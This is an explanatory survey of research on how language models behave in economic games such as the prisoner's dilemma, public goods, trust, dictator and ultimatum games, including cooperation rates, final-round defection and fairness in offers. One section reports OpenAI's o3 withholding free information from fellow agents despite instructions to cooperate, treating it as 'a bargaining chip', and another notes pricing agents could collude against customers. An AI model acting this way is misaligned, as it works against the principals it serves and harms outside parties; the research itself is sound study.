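# How language models cooperate, share and take risks, and whether they can be relied on for decisions

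## The games and gambles used to test a language model

An economic game is a small decision problem with fixed rules and payoffs, usually in money, that experimenters give to volunteers to see what they choose. Many of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates. *Economic Games* (Milinski, 2026) describes the method as a way to study how individuals decide when faced with that conflict. Economists also use gambles, which have no second player and measure how much risk a person will accept.

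Since about 2023, researchers have put the same games and gambles to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model continues the text it is given, so a researcher can describe a game in words, ask for a move and record the answer. Researchers are looking for behavioural tendencies, which are regular patterns in what a model chooses when the instructions leave the choice open. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or intentions.

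### What the experiments are for

The approach reached economics in 2023, when John Horton circulated a paper whose first draft used the now-retired model GPT-3. The revised version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023), proposes treating a model as a *Homo silicus*, a cheap stand-in for human subjects. The researchers give the model a persona, such as a socialist or a libertarian, ask it a question from an old human experiment, and check whether its answers shift as people's would. They want to learn about people, and they note that research on how the models themselves behave is a separate direction that is also valuable.

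In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) set GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against each other and against simple fixed strategies in order to describe the models themselves. Predicting from such a description what a model will do in an actual job is harder. It requires predictive validity, which means that the test result forecasts behaviour in the real task, and somebody has to observe that task to find out whether it does. Description and prediction are the uses that matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, because a model could imitate humans very poorly and still behave regularly enough to depend on.

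A study's purpose shapes its prompt, the text a researcher gives the model. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, wanted to reproduce human play, so their prompt tells the model "you are a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies" and instructs it to maximise total points. Both instructions are sensible in a simulation of people, but a cooperation rate from that prompt is weak evidence of what the same model does without an assigned character or goal.

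The jobs themselves come in three kinds, here called decision roles:

- An adviser leaves the decision to a person. Someone with savings in the bank asks a chatbot how much to move into shares, reads the answer, and then decides.
- A delegate acts for the person. Someone asks it to find a washing machine under a certain price, and it compares offers, haggles and pays.
- A market participant decides among other models. Two online shops sell the same headphones, and each lets a model reset its price every night.

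The principal is the person or organisation that the model advises or acts for. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives two real examples of models in this role: a Perplexity shopping assistant that already completes purchases, and emerging marketplaces with AI agents on both sides of a deal.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Affonso uses for the standard version, the points are these:

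| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | you 0, the other 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, the other 0 | 1 each |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so in a single round a player who cares only about points will defect. The opponent can reason the same way, and they end with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

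A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff (5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the "sucker's" payoff (0). Researchers often add that 2R must exceed T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. These payoffs meet that condition, since 6 exceeds 5, but it is easy to break by accident. Affonso's "harsh" variant raises the temptation to 7, so two players who alternate would average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. This makes a low cooperation rate in that variant harder to read as a failure to cooperate.

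"Cooperate" is only the name of a move, which isn't necessarily good for anyone outside the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives price setting by two rival firms as a situation often said to have the dilemma's structure. The firms cooperate by keeping prices high, so their customers pay more.

People cooperate far more than the argument from self-interest predicts. The usual benchmark is a cooperation rate of about 37 per cent in one-shot games. Affonso takes this figure from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. However, it is an average over games with different payoffs, and payoffs affect how often people cooperate. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied the payoffs systematically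 across three experiments with 1,993 people. Their most robust finding was that cooperation rises with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which they write as (R − P)/R. That gain is two thirds in the table above, but one third in Affonso's "mild" variant, where mutual defection gives 2 and the temptation is 4.

Cooperation also depends on how players are paired. In the human data that Gao and Raffo use for comparison, people playing a 100-round game cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Whether a model that cooperated 40 per cent of the time would look selfish or generous therefore depends on which figure it is compared with.

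### From prompt to choice rate

Most experiments of this kind follow a format that Affonso credits to Akata and colleagues. The prompt has three blocks. The first explains the rules in ordinary sentences: the payoffs, the number of rounds and who the other player is. The second lists both players' moves and points from every earlier round. The third asks for a choice in the current round. A small program sends the prompt, reads the reply, works out the points, adds a line to the history and sends the updated prompt. It has to include the history every time because the model's only record of earlier rounds is the prompt.

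Affonso labels the options with neutral letters such as J and F, draws the pair at random for each game, and shuffles the order in which the options appear. Gao and Raffo label them blue and yellow. These labels avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect" because a model may respond to the word and ignore the payoffs. Other studies leave the words in. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used a prompt that names the game and offers "cooperate" or "defect", after a pilot in which the researchers tried several wordings and kept the one with the most consistent results. That is a reasonable way to get clean data, but the published figures don't cover the wordings that gave less consistent results.

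A model may still recognise a game with neutral labels, because the payoffs are unchanged and its training data includes a great deal of published social science. Horton and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce a result it has memorised, which makes a fragile finding look reliable.

One run shows very little about how a model chooses, because the reply is partly random. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws from those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely option. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives J a probability of 70 per cent and F 30 per cent at temperature 1, the split becomes about 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5, and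 close to zero the answer is J practically every time. A low temperature can therefore make a model look perfectly decided when its underlying probabilities are fairly mixed.

Researchers mostly set the temperature well above zero. Lorè and Heydari, in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), chose 0.8, partly because it matched the default in consumer chatbots and partly because lower settings might hide that the model's choices are probabilistic. Affonso used 1.0. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), used 0.7 and also checked 0.1 and 1.0.

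The researcher then repeats the run and calculates the cooperation rate, which is the share of choices in a social dilemma that are cooperative. More repeats make the rate more reliable. For a true rate of 50 per cent, 100 independent answers give a margin of roughly 10 percentage points either way, and 20 answers give about 22. Rounds within one game are not independent, since a single early defection can affect every later round, so it is safer to count whole games. *Nicer Than Humans* has 100 repeats of each 100-round game, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* has 20 per pairing. Affonso ran five games per combination for most models but only one for the nine most advanced, which limits what can be concluded about any one of those nine in a particular game.

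Two smaller points affect the comparison with people. When a model returned something other than a valid move, Gao and Raffo discarded the reply and asked again, so their rates describe only the valid replies. Human volunteers in these experiments also usually take home real money, while a model has nothing to gain or lose, whether the prompt mentions ten dollars or a thousand.

### When the last round is known

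Repeating the dilemma gives players a reason to cooperate, because a partner can punish defection in the next round. That reason disappears if both players know when the game will end. In a ten-round game, no one can punish defection after round 10, so both players defect, as they would in a one-shot dilemma. In round 9, both know they will defect in round 10 whatever happens, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who follow this argument, called backward induction, score 10 points each over the game, compared with 30 each if they cooperate throughout.

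The logic is sound, but it relies on strong assumptions about the players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player must be certain that the other is rational and that the other is equally certain about them. Each must also keep believing this after a long run of cooperation that rational players should never have produced. If a player even slightly suspects that the opponent might reward cooperation, it can be rational to cooperate until near the end. Real people do roughly that, and Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round of such games at 10 to 20 per cent.

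The final round, round 10, is unusually informative because a model can no longer be cooperating to gain its partner's goodwill for later rounds, as it might in round 5. Even so, a model that cooperates in round 10 may tend to cooperate regardless of reward, or it may just not have applied the argument that cooperating then brings no later benefit. Affonso concedes that the choices alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

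Backward induction doesn't work without a known last round. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability p, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − p) on average. Defecting at once is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + p/(1 − p) on average. The two are equal at p = 1/2. Above that, even entirely selfish players can sustain cooperation, so a sentence in the prompt about how long the game lasts can change the sensible move.

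### The public goods game

The same conflict exists in groups. CORE Econ's *Public goods game* describes a classroom version in which, in each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each player then gets 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, which is the same as multiplying the pot by 1.6 and sharing it equally.

If all four players contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each player receives 24. The free rider also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44, while the other three end with 24. Whatever the others do, a player loses a net 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

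People still contribute an average of 37.7 per cent of their tokens, according to the meta-analysis that Affonso cites. Players can contribute any amount, so the result is a share of the tokens they were given, which is hard to compare with a count of yes-or-no choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of Affonso's model comparisons nonetheless pool ten "cooperation" games of both kinds, so the human figure is only a rough benchmark for those averages.

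### Dividing and entrusting money

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A player interested only in money gives nothing. People typically give 20 to 30 per cent, according to Affonso's summary. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked volunteers how appropriate each possible split of £10 would be if a person had delegated the decision to a language model.

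In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum of money, and the responder either accepts the offer or refuses it and leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer the minimum. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2025), first published in 2004, is a meta-analysis of 37 papers. It found that proposers offer 40 per cent of the sum on average and that responders reject about 16 per cent of offers. Proposers offered a smaller share when the sum was larger.

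Comparing how a player acts in the ultimatum game and the dictator game helps to separate generosity from caution. Someone who offers 40 per cent when the other player can reject the split, but gives only 10 per cent when they can't, made the larger offer mostly to get it accepted. Comparing models with people is less straightforward when the model is the responder, because it loses nothing by refusing an unfair offer, while a person gives up real money.

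In the trust game, an investor with 10 tokens chooses how many to send to a trustee, the experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much as he or she likes. A selfish investor who expects the trustee to be selfish too sends nothing, because nothing would come back. Affonso quotes figures from human experiments in which investors send about 50 per cent of their tokens and trustees return about 37 per cent of the tripled amount. On those averages, an investor who sends 5 tokens gets back about 5.5, a gain of about half a token.

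### A sure amount or a gamble

A gamble needs no opponent. An experimenter might, for example, offer a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The expected value, the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability, is $50. The experimenter then asks the chooser to pick between this gamble and a sure amount, starting at $20, then $30, and so on upwards. Most choosers take the gamble when the sure amount is low and switch to the sure amount as it rises. The sure amount they find exactly as good as the gamble is their certainty equivalent. A chooser who switches at $50 is risk-neutral, and one who already takes the sure money at $40 is risk-averse.

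A researcher can ask a model each question many times and plot how often it chooses the gamble at each sure amount. If the rate falls gradually as the sure amount rises, the model may be close to indifferent over a wide range of amounts, or its answers may be noisy.

Even a clean certainty equivalent may measure something besides an attitude to risk. Horton and colleagues rebuilt an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea on the "fourfold pattern", in which people tend to be cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses but take chances on unlikely gains and likely losses. Oprea found the same pattern when participants faced no risk, only a calculation of similar difficulty, and concluded that much of it is a response to complexity. A model that undervalues a gamble could likewise be doing the arithmetic badly.

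The label "risk" also covers games like chicken, which is in Affonso's risk category. Two players head for a collision, and each decides whether to swerve. Swerving is the safe move, but whether it is the better one depends on what the other player does, so a model's choice reflects both its caution and its guess about the opponent. The result can't replace a certainty equivalent, and a low score is weak evidence about how a model would advise someone on a pension.

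## Cooperation in repeated games

In April 2026 Affonso reported on 25 models from seven developers that played 38 games, making 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The usual human rate, about 37 per cent, is near the middle of that range.

The models differed much less on other measures than on cooperation. In coordination games, where players mostly do better by matching their choices, scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso compares the spreads using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, a score for how many steps ahead a model reasons about what others will do. The same calculation on the published cooperation rates gives about 0.5.

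The paper's opening figure labels the cooperation rate a prisoner's dilemma rate, but only four of the ten games it covers are versions of that dilemma. In one of the others, players decide whether to go to a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded, and "cooperation" means something rather different there.

### How much the developer explains

Affonso attributes the spread mainly to which company trained the model. The four most advanced Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5 and 6.3 per cent of the time. But rates also vary widely within companies, from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent at OpenAI and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent at Google. Some of this variation reflects changes from one model generation to the next.

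Affonso writes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than model size does, but the table cited in support contains only averages and ranges. In a rough check using the published rates, grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance. Splitting them into just two groups, the nine most advanced models and the sixteen mostly cheaper ones, accounts for about 36 per cent, so the data fit an effect of size nearly as well.

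The two groups also faced different opponents. The advanced models played only simple programs, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The cheaper models played these programs and each other, and several of the cheaper models almost always defect. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72 per cent of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheap model, was doing so only 50 per cent of the time.

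This matters because both models mostly repay cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. If Haiku 4.5 had met cooperation as often as Opus 4.6 did, and responded as it normally does, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51 per cent instead of 37, closing nearly half the gap between them. The estimate is crude, since a model's own moves affect how a tit-for-tat opponent responds. Opponents' behaviour doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's low score, because it cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even when the opponent had just cooperated.

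### What happens in round 10

Affonso's prompts state the number of rounds. These are the percentages of games in which five of the models cooperated in selected rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
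| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 opened every game by cooperating. It cooperated less often in round 2, presumably to retaliate against programs that had defected in round 1. Its cooperation barely changed between rounds 9 and 10, going from 40 of 72 games to 41. Affonso calls this pattern terminal cooperation and also finds it in Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

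Gemini 3 Pro behaved similarly for nine rounds. It cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round 9, then defected in every game in round 10. Affonso calls this strategic exploitation. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in fewer than 3 per cent of games in every round.

The patterns don't consistently match the models' developers. Cooperation by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 collapses in round 10, much as it does for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation falls by nearly half, which fits none of the three descriptions.

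### A value or a missed step

Affonso suggests that the Claude models cooperate in round 10 because training has made cooperation something like a final value for them, worth choosing even when it brings no reward. The paper notes in support that these models still mention fairness and mutual benefit in the text they write before choosing, through the last round. Another possibility is that the models overlook that the last round is different. That would be surprising, because noticing it requires no theory about the opponent and no long chain of reasoning back to round 1.

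In January 2026, Pal, Mallela and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Five models played each other and themselves over ten rounds. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated in every round, while GPT-5 defected in every game, but only in round 10.

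The researchers then added single sentences to the prompt of a game with no stated end. When told "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. One ordinary instruction was enough to end their cooperation, which counts against the idea that cooperation is a fixed value in these models. The switch isn't good evidence of careful reasoning either, because in a game with no known end, constant defection is a poor way to collect points from a partner who retaliates. GPT-5, the only model that had identified the last round, did not switch to constant defection. The other three seem to have responded more to the wording of the prompt and less to the structure of the game than GPT-5 did.

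*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas played only once, so the first round was also the last. Recent models consistently defected, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. But the models were told to pursue their own payoff, so the result doesn't show what they would do if the goal were left open.

GPT-4, an older model, sometimes treated the lack of future rounds as a reason to cooperate rather than defect. In the 2024 journal version of Lorè and Heydari's *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, it played a dilemma presented as a matter between friends. It reasoned that it should cooperate because the choice would happen only once, leaving no chance to repair the friendship afterwards. Its cooperation looks more like the result of a value than a failure to notice that the game had only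 one round, although the friendly setting probably contributed.

For most of the models in these tests, cooperation therefore looks like a default that a stated goal can override. It is unclear whether this is also true of Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso planned versions of the experiment with different goals and cover stories but did not run them at scale.

### Reciprocation and forgiveness

A cooperation rate doesn't show how a model responds to its opponent, so Affonso also calculates how often each model cooperates after its opponent has cooperated (reciprocation) and after its opponent has defected (forgiveness). The paper's main text uses these rates to sort models into four types.

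| Type | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | over 60% | under 10% | Claude Opus 4.6: 92.8% and 4.5% |
| Grudge-holder | over 60% | under 3% | Gemini 3 Flash: 83.6% and 0.3% |
| Unconditional defector | under 20% | under 10% | GPT-5 Nano: 2.1% and 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | less often than after defection | more often than after cooperation | Llama 3.3 70B: 14.3% and 22.2% |

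Eight of the 25 models fit none of these, and the supplement classes them as "moderate" or "weak" reciprocators. The useful distinction is between models that respond to their partner's behaviour and models that hardly do. GPT-5 Nano defects against both generous and hostile partners, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 behaves very differently towards the two.

The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 forgave about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro about 5 of 181, but the paper classifies them as different types. GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5 per cent of defections, which meets the definition of a grudge-holder, yet the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

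These thresholds would also misclassify tit-for-tat as holding grudges. A tit-for-tat player cooperates after every cooperative move and never after a defection, so it meets the thresholds, but it cooperates again as soon as its opponent does. To detect a grudge, a researcher has to see what a model does when an opponent defects and then goes back to cooperating.

The anti-reciprocator may not be a stable type. Pal and colleagues tested the same Llama model and found ordinary reciprocity. It always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, but did so in only 13 of 50 trials after the other player had exploited it. They used one game, always listed the cooperative option first, and asked for a single letter with no explanation, whereas Affonso pooled ten games and shuffled the options. Any of these differences could matter, and together they were enough to reverse the result.

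### The earlier picture

Akata and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested whether models from 2023 and earlier would keep defecting against an opponent that had defected only once. In their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player received 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 10 and the other player 0. One opponent was a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. It still rarely returned to cooperation when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, the currency and the cover story.

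The researchers describe GPT-4 as unforgiving, but it may simply have chosen the higher-scoring move. The program never retaliated, so GPT-4 scored 10 points a round by defecting and would have scored 8 by cooperating. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which fits that explanation. It went back to cooperating when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

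Models of that generation already differed widely in how much they cooperated. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), contrasts GPT-4 with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which were at least as cooperative as a typical person over 100 rounds.

GPT-4's clearest failure came in a coordination game where players earn points only when they choose the same option. Matching on the first option gives one player 10 points and the other 7, and matching on the second gives the reverse. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a program that took turns, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so the two matched only half the time. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 would earn 50 points this way, compared with 85 if it took turns too.

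GPT-4 could have done better, because when asked, it correctly predicted the program's alternating moves from round 5 onwards. It coordinated more successfully, including with human partners, when the researchers had it write down a prediction before each choice. A model can evidently predict a partner's move without acting on the prediction, so it is risky to infer from its choices what it can work out.

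### A fixed depth of reasoning

People change how they play during a repeated game. In public goods games, they typically contribute about half of their tokens at first and then less and less. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026), Teo examined whether models also change and concluded that they play at a fixed depth of reasoning.

The idea comes from a theory called level-k reasoning. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick without thinking about the others, and their picks average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, two thirds of 50. A level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22, and so on down towards zero. People mostly stop after one or two steps, and they can move to a different level as they see what others do. A static player keeps the same level throughout.

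Teo ran six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 in this guessing game and in a ten-round public goods game with four players. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

Teo then varied what the prompt said about the end of the game. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end than when it did. Yet when the prompt marked the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount in all but one setting. Teo interprets this to mean that the model retrieves a level of cooperation suited to the kind of game, rather than calculating one from its position in the game.

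The evidence for static play across rounds is good, at least for this family. The evidence that larger models reason more deeply is weaker. In the guessing game, the pattern holds only if two of the six model sizes are excluded, including the largest, which answered 44.4 at every temperature. The remaining four would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24.

Teo accepts that the most advanced models may be different, and the round-10 results suggest that some are. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly responded to the final round, but GPT-5 still cooperated in round 9 of every game, and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated exactly as often in round 9 as in round 8. With full backward induction, they would have defected from round 1. They may be reasoning exactly one step ahead, or they may expect their partners to cooperate until the end, in which case waiting until round 10 to defect is the most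 profitable plan.

### Help that costs nothing

In all of these dilemmas, a model can gain by defecting. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed this incentive. They put ten copies of one model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each copy had tasks that required four pieces of information, mostly held by other copies. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept it too. They instructed every copy in its prompt to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

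The best plan is to ask for what is missing, send whatever others ask for, and hand in finished tasks. A program following this plan completed 204 tasks. Among eight models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

To test whether low scores came from withholding information or from incompetence, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could ask for information and submit tasks well. When the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite weakness, reaching 26 per cent when it had to ask and 86 per cent when it only had to answer.

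The notes o3 wrote before acting support the conclusion that it was withholding. About 39 per cent of them contained language about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

The same conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. The researchers class it as a model that withholds because it fell to 17 per cent when the system made the requests. But it had answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary version, and almost none of its notes mention withholding. It may simply have been unable to handle so many automatic requests.

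Paying the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Spelling out the best plan in the prompt nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Across the eight models, general ability was practically unrelated to how well they cooperated, which is a milder result than the question in the paper's title suggests. This comparison does not show whether longer reasoning makes a given model more selfish.

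### Changing the game instead of the model

The bonus worked by changing the payoff for cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this for models that pursue their own payoff. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

A contract is the most direct remedy. For example, both players could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 1.5. A lone defector would then end with 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and the cooperator would also end with 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player would therefore do better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 has this effect.

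A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of players who delegate their decision to it. It can announce that it will cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A player who delegates then can't be exploited, and a player who doesn't delegate when their partner does gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

The researchers also tested repetition with the same partner, and reputation, where partners change but each player sees the other's record. In theory all four arrangements can support cooperation between selfish players. In practice they differed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 the result when everyone cooperates, Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives these averages for the six models:

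| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with former partners' records too | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.321 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.587 |
| Mediator | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.801 |

The models did worse when they were given more of their partner's history. Tewolde tentatively suggests that this is because contracts and mediators make the consequences of a choice explicit, while the model has to interpret a record for itself. He also warns that the ranking applies to the particular versions of the mechanisms tested, and that a better-designed reputation system might do well.

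The researchers then simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Cooperation almost vanished without any arrangement, but the score rose above 0.99 with repetition, a mediator or a contract, because the cooperative models earned the most in those conditions.

Smaller and older models may not react when their partners change. In October 2026 Gao and Raffo reported that Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds, both with a fixed partner and with changing partners. With changing partners, Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, while Phi Mini MoE's rose from 28 to 50 per cent. People cooperated about half as often with changing partners as with a fixed one. None of these studies, including Gao and Raffo's, covers a model released since summer 2026, so they don't show how the newest models play.

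### When cooperation serves the principal

A high cooperation rate is desirable in a delegate only if the model also protects itself. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if a delegate cooperates for all ten rounds and its partner defects only in the last, the person it represents gets 27 points and the partner gets 32. A delegate that always defects does far worse against tit-for-tat, getting 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Being exploited once at the end does little harm here, but it would do much more if most of the money changed hands in the final round, as it may when a supplier asks for full payment before the last delivery.

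Forgiveness can also lower a model's score. In the main experiment by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 defected whenever the other player had just exploited it, but always cooperated after a round in which both had defected. A partner that defects every time therefore alternates between 5 points and 1, for a total of 30 over ten rounds. Steady cooperation would earn the partner the same 30, but would earn Claude's principal 30 instead of 5. If the temptation payoff were 7, as in Affonso's harsh version, the partner would get 40 by always defecting and would have a clear reason to exploit the model.

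That prompt showed the model only the previous round. When shown two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 also defected after a cooperative round if the partner had exploited it in the round before that, so some of the weakness may come from the limited history in the prompt.

Among the sixteen models that Affonso tested against each other, those that cooperated more did not demand a smaller share in bargaining games. A high cooperation rate therefore doesn't show that a model will give way easily in other settings.

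Tewolde points out that agents can also collude to benefit themselves while harming people outside the game. For example, a model that sets prices for a shop might reciprocate, forgive a rival's occasional lapses and never undercut it. The model would score very well on every measure of cooperation, but customers would pay higher prices.

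## Dividing money: fairness in dictator and ultimatum games

Cooperation in a social dilemma creates extra money, but in the dictator and ultimatum games the total is fixed, so each dollar for one player is a dollar less for the other. When a model plays on someone's behalf, any money it gives away comes out of that person's share.

### A formula for disliking inequality

Economists often describe fairness with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It assumes that people want money but also dislike unequal outcomes, whichever side they are on:

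U = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

U is how much a player values the outcome. α measures the player's dislike of having less than the other player, and β measures the dislike of having more, sometimes called guilt by economists. If both are zero, the player cares only about their own money.

If a proposer offers 20 out of 100, a responder who accepts gets 20 but ends up 60 behind, which is worth 20 − 60α. Rejecting is worth 0 because both players get nothing, so the responder rejects if α exceeds one third. In general, the lowest share a responder will accept is α/(1 + 2α). This share approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so even a very envious responder accepts an even split.

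*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. A responder with an α of 0.6 would reject any offer below about 27 per cent of the total.

When a dictator who is ahead gives away one more dollar, it costs a dollar but shrinks the lead by two, which is worth 2β. The dictator therefore keeps giving until the split is even if β is above one half, and gives nothing if β is below one half. Past the even split, each dollar given costs a dollar and also puts the dictator two dollars further behind, so nobody with these preferences gives more than half. The same is true in the ultimatum game, because the responder already accepts half and a larger offer gains the proposer nothing. The formula therefore can't fully explain why a model would offer 70 per cent.

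### Three kinds of offer

Some models do make such offers. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, January 2026) reports on six models that played the ultimatum game with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The other player was either a person or another AI. In half of the prompts, the model divided the money on its own behalf, and in the other half it advised a user who asked how much to propose. The researchers ran each combination about 50 times. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share the model would accept or advise a user to accept.

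| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort models' behaviour into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the logical Star Trek character, a model tries to maximise its payoff by offering as little as possible and accepting almost anything. In "human mode" it offers something near an even split and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode" it gives away considerably more than half.

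The modes describe answers better than they describe models, because one model can switch between them. The researchers' most detailed regression for DeepSeek explains 94 per cent of the variation in its offers. According to that regression, the model offered about half whenever the other player was a person, but suggested about 10 per cent when it advised a user facing an AI. When it played for itself against an AI, its offer fell from 54 per cent of $10 to about 6 per cent of $10,000. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, GPT-5 mini hardly changed, and Gemma offered a larger share.

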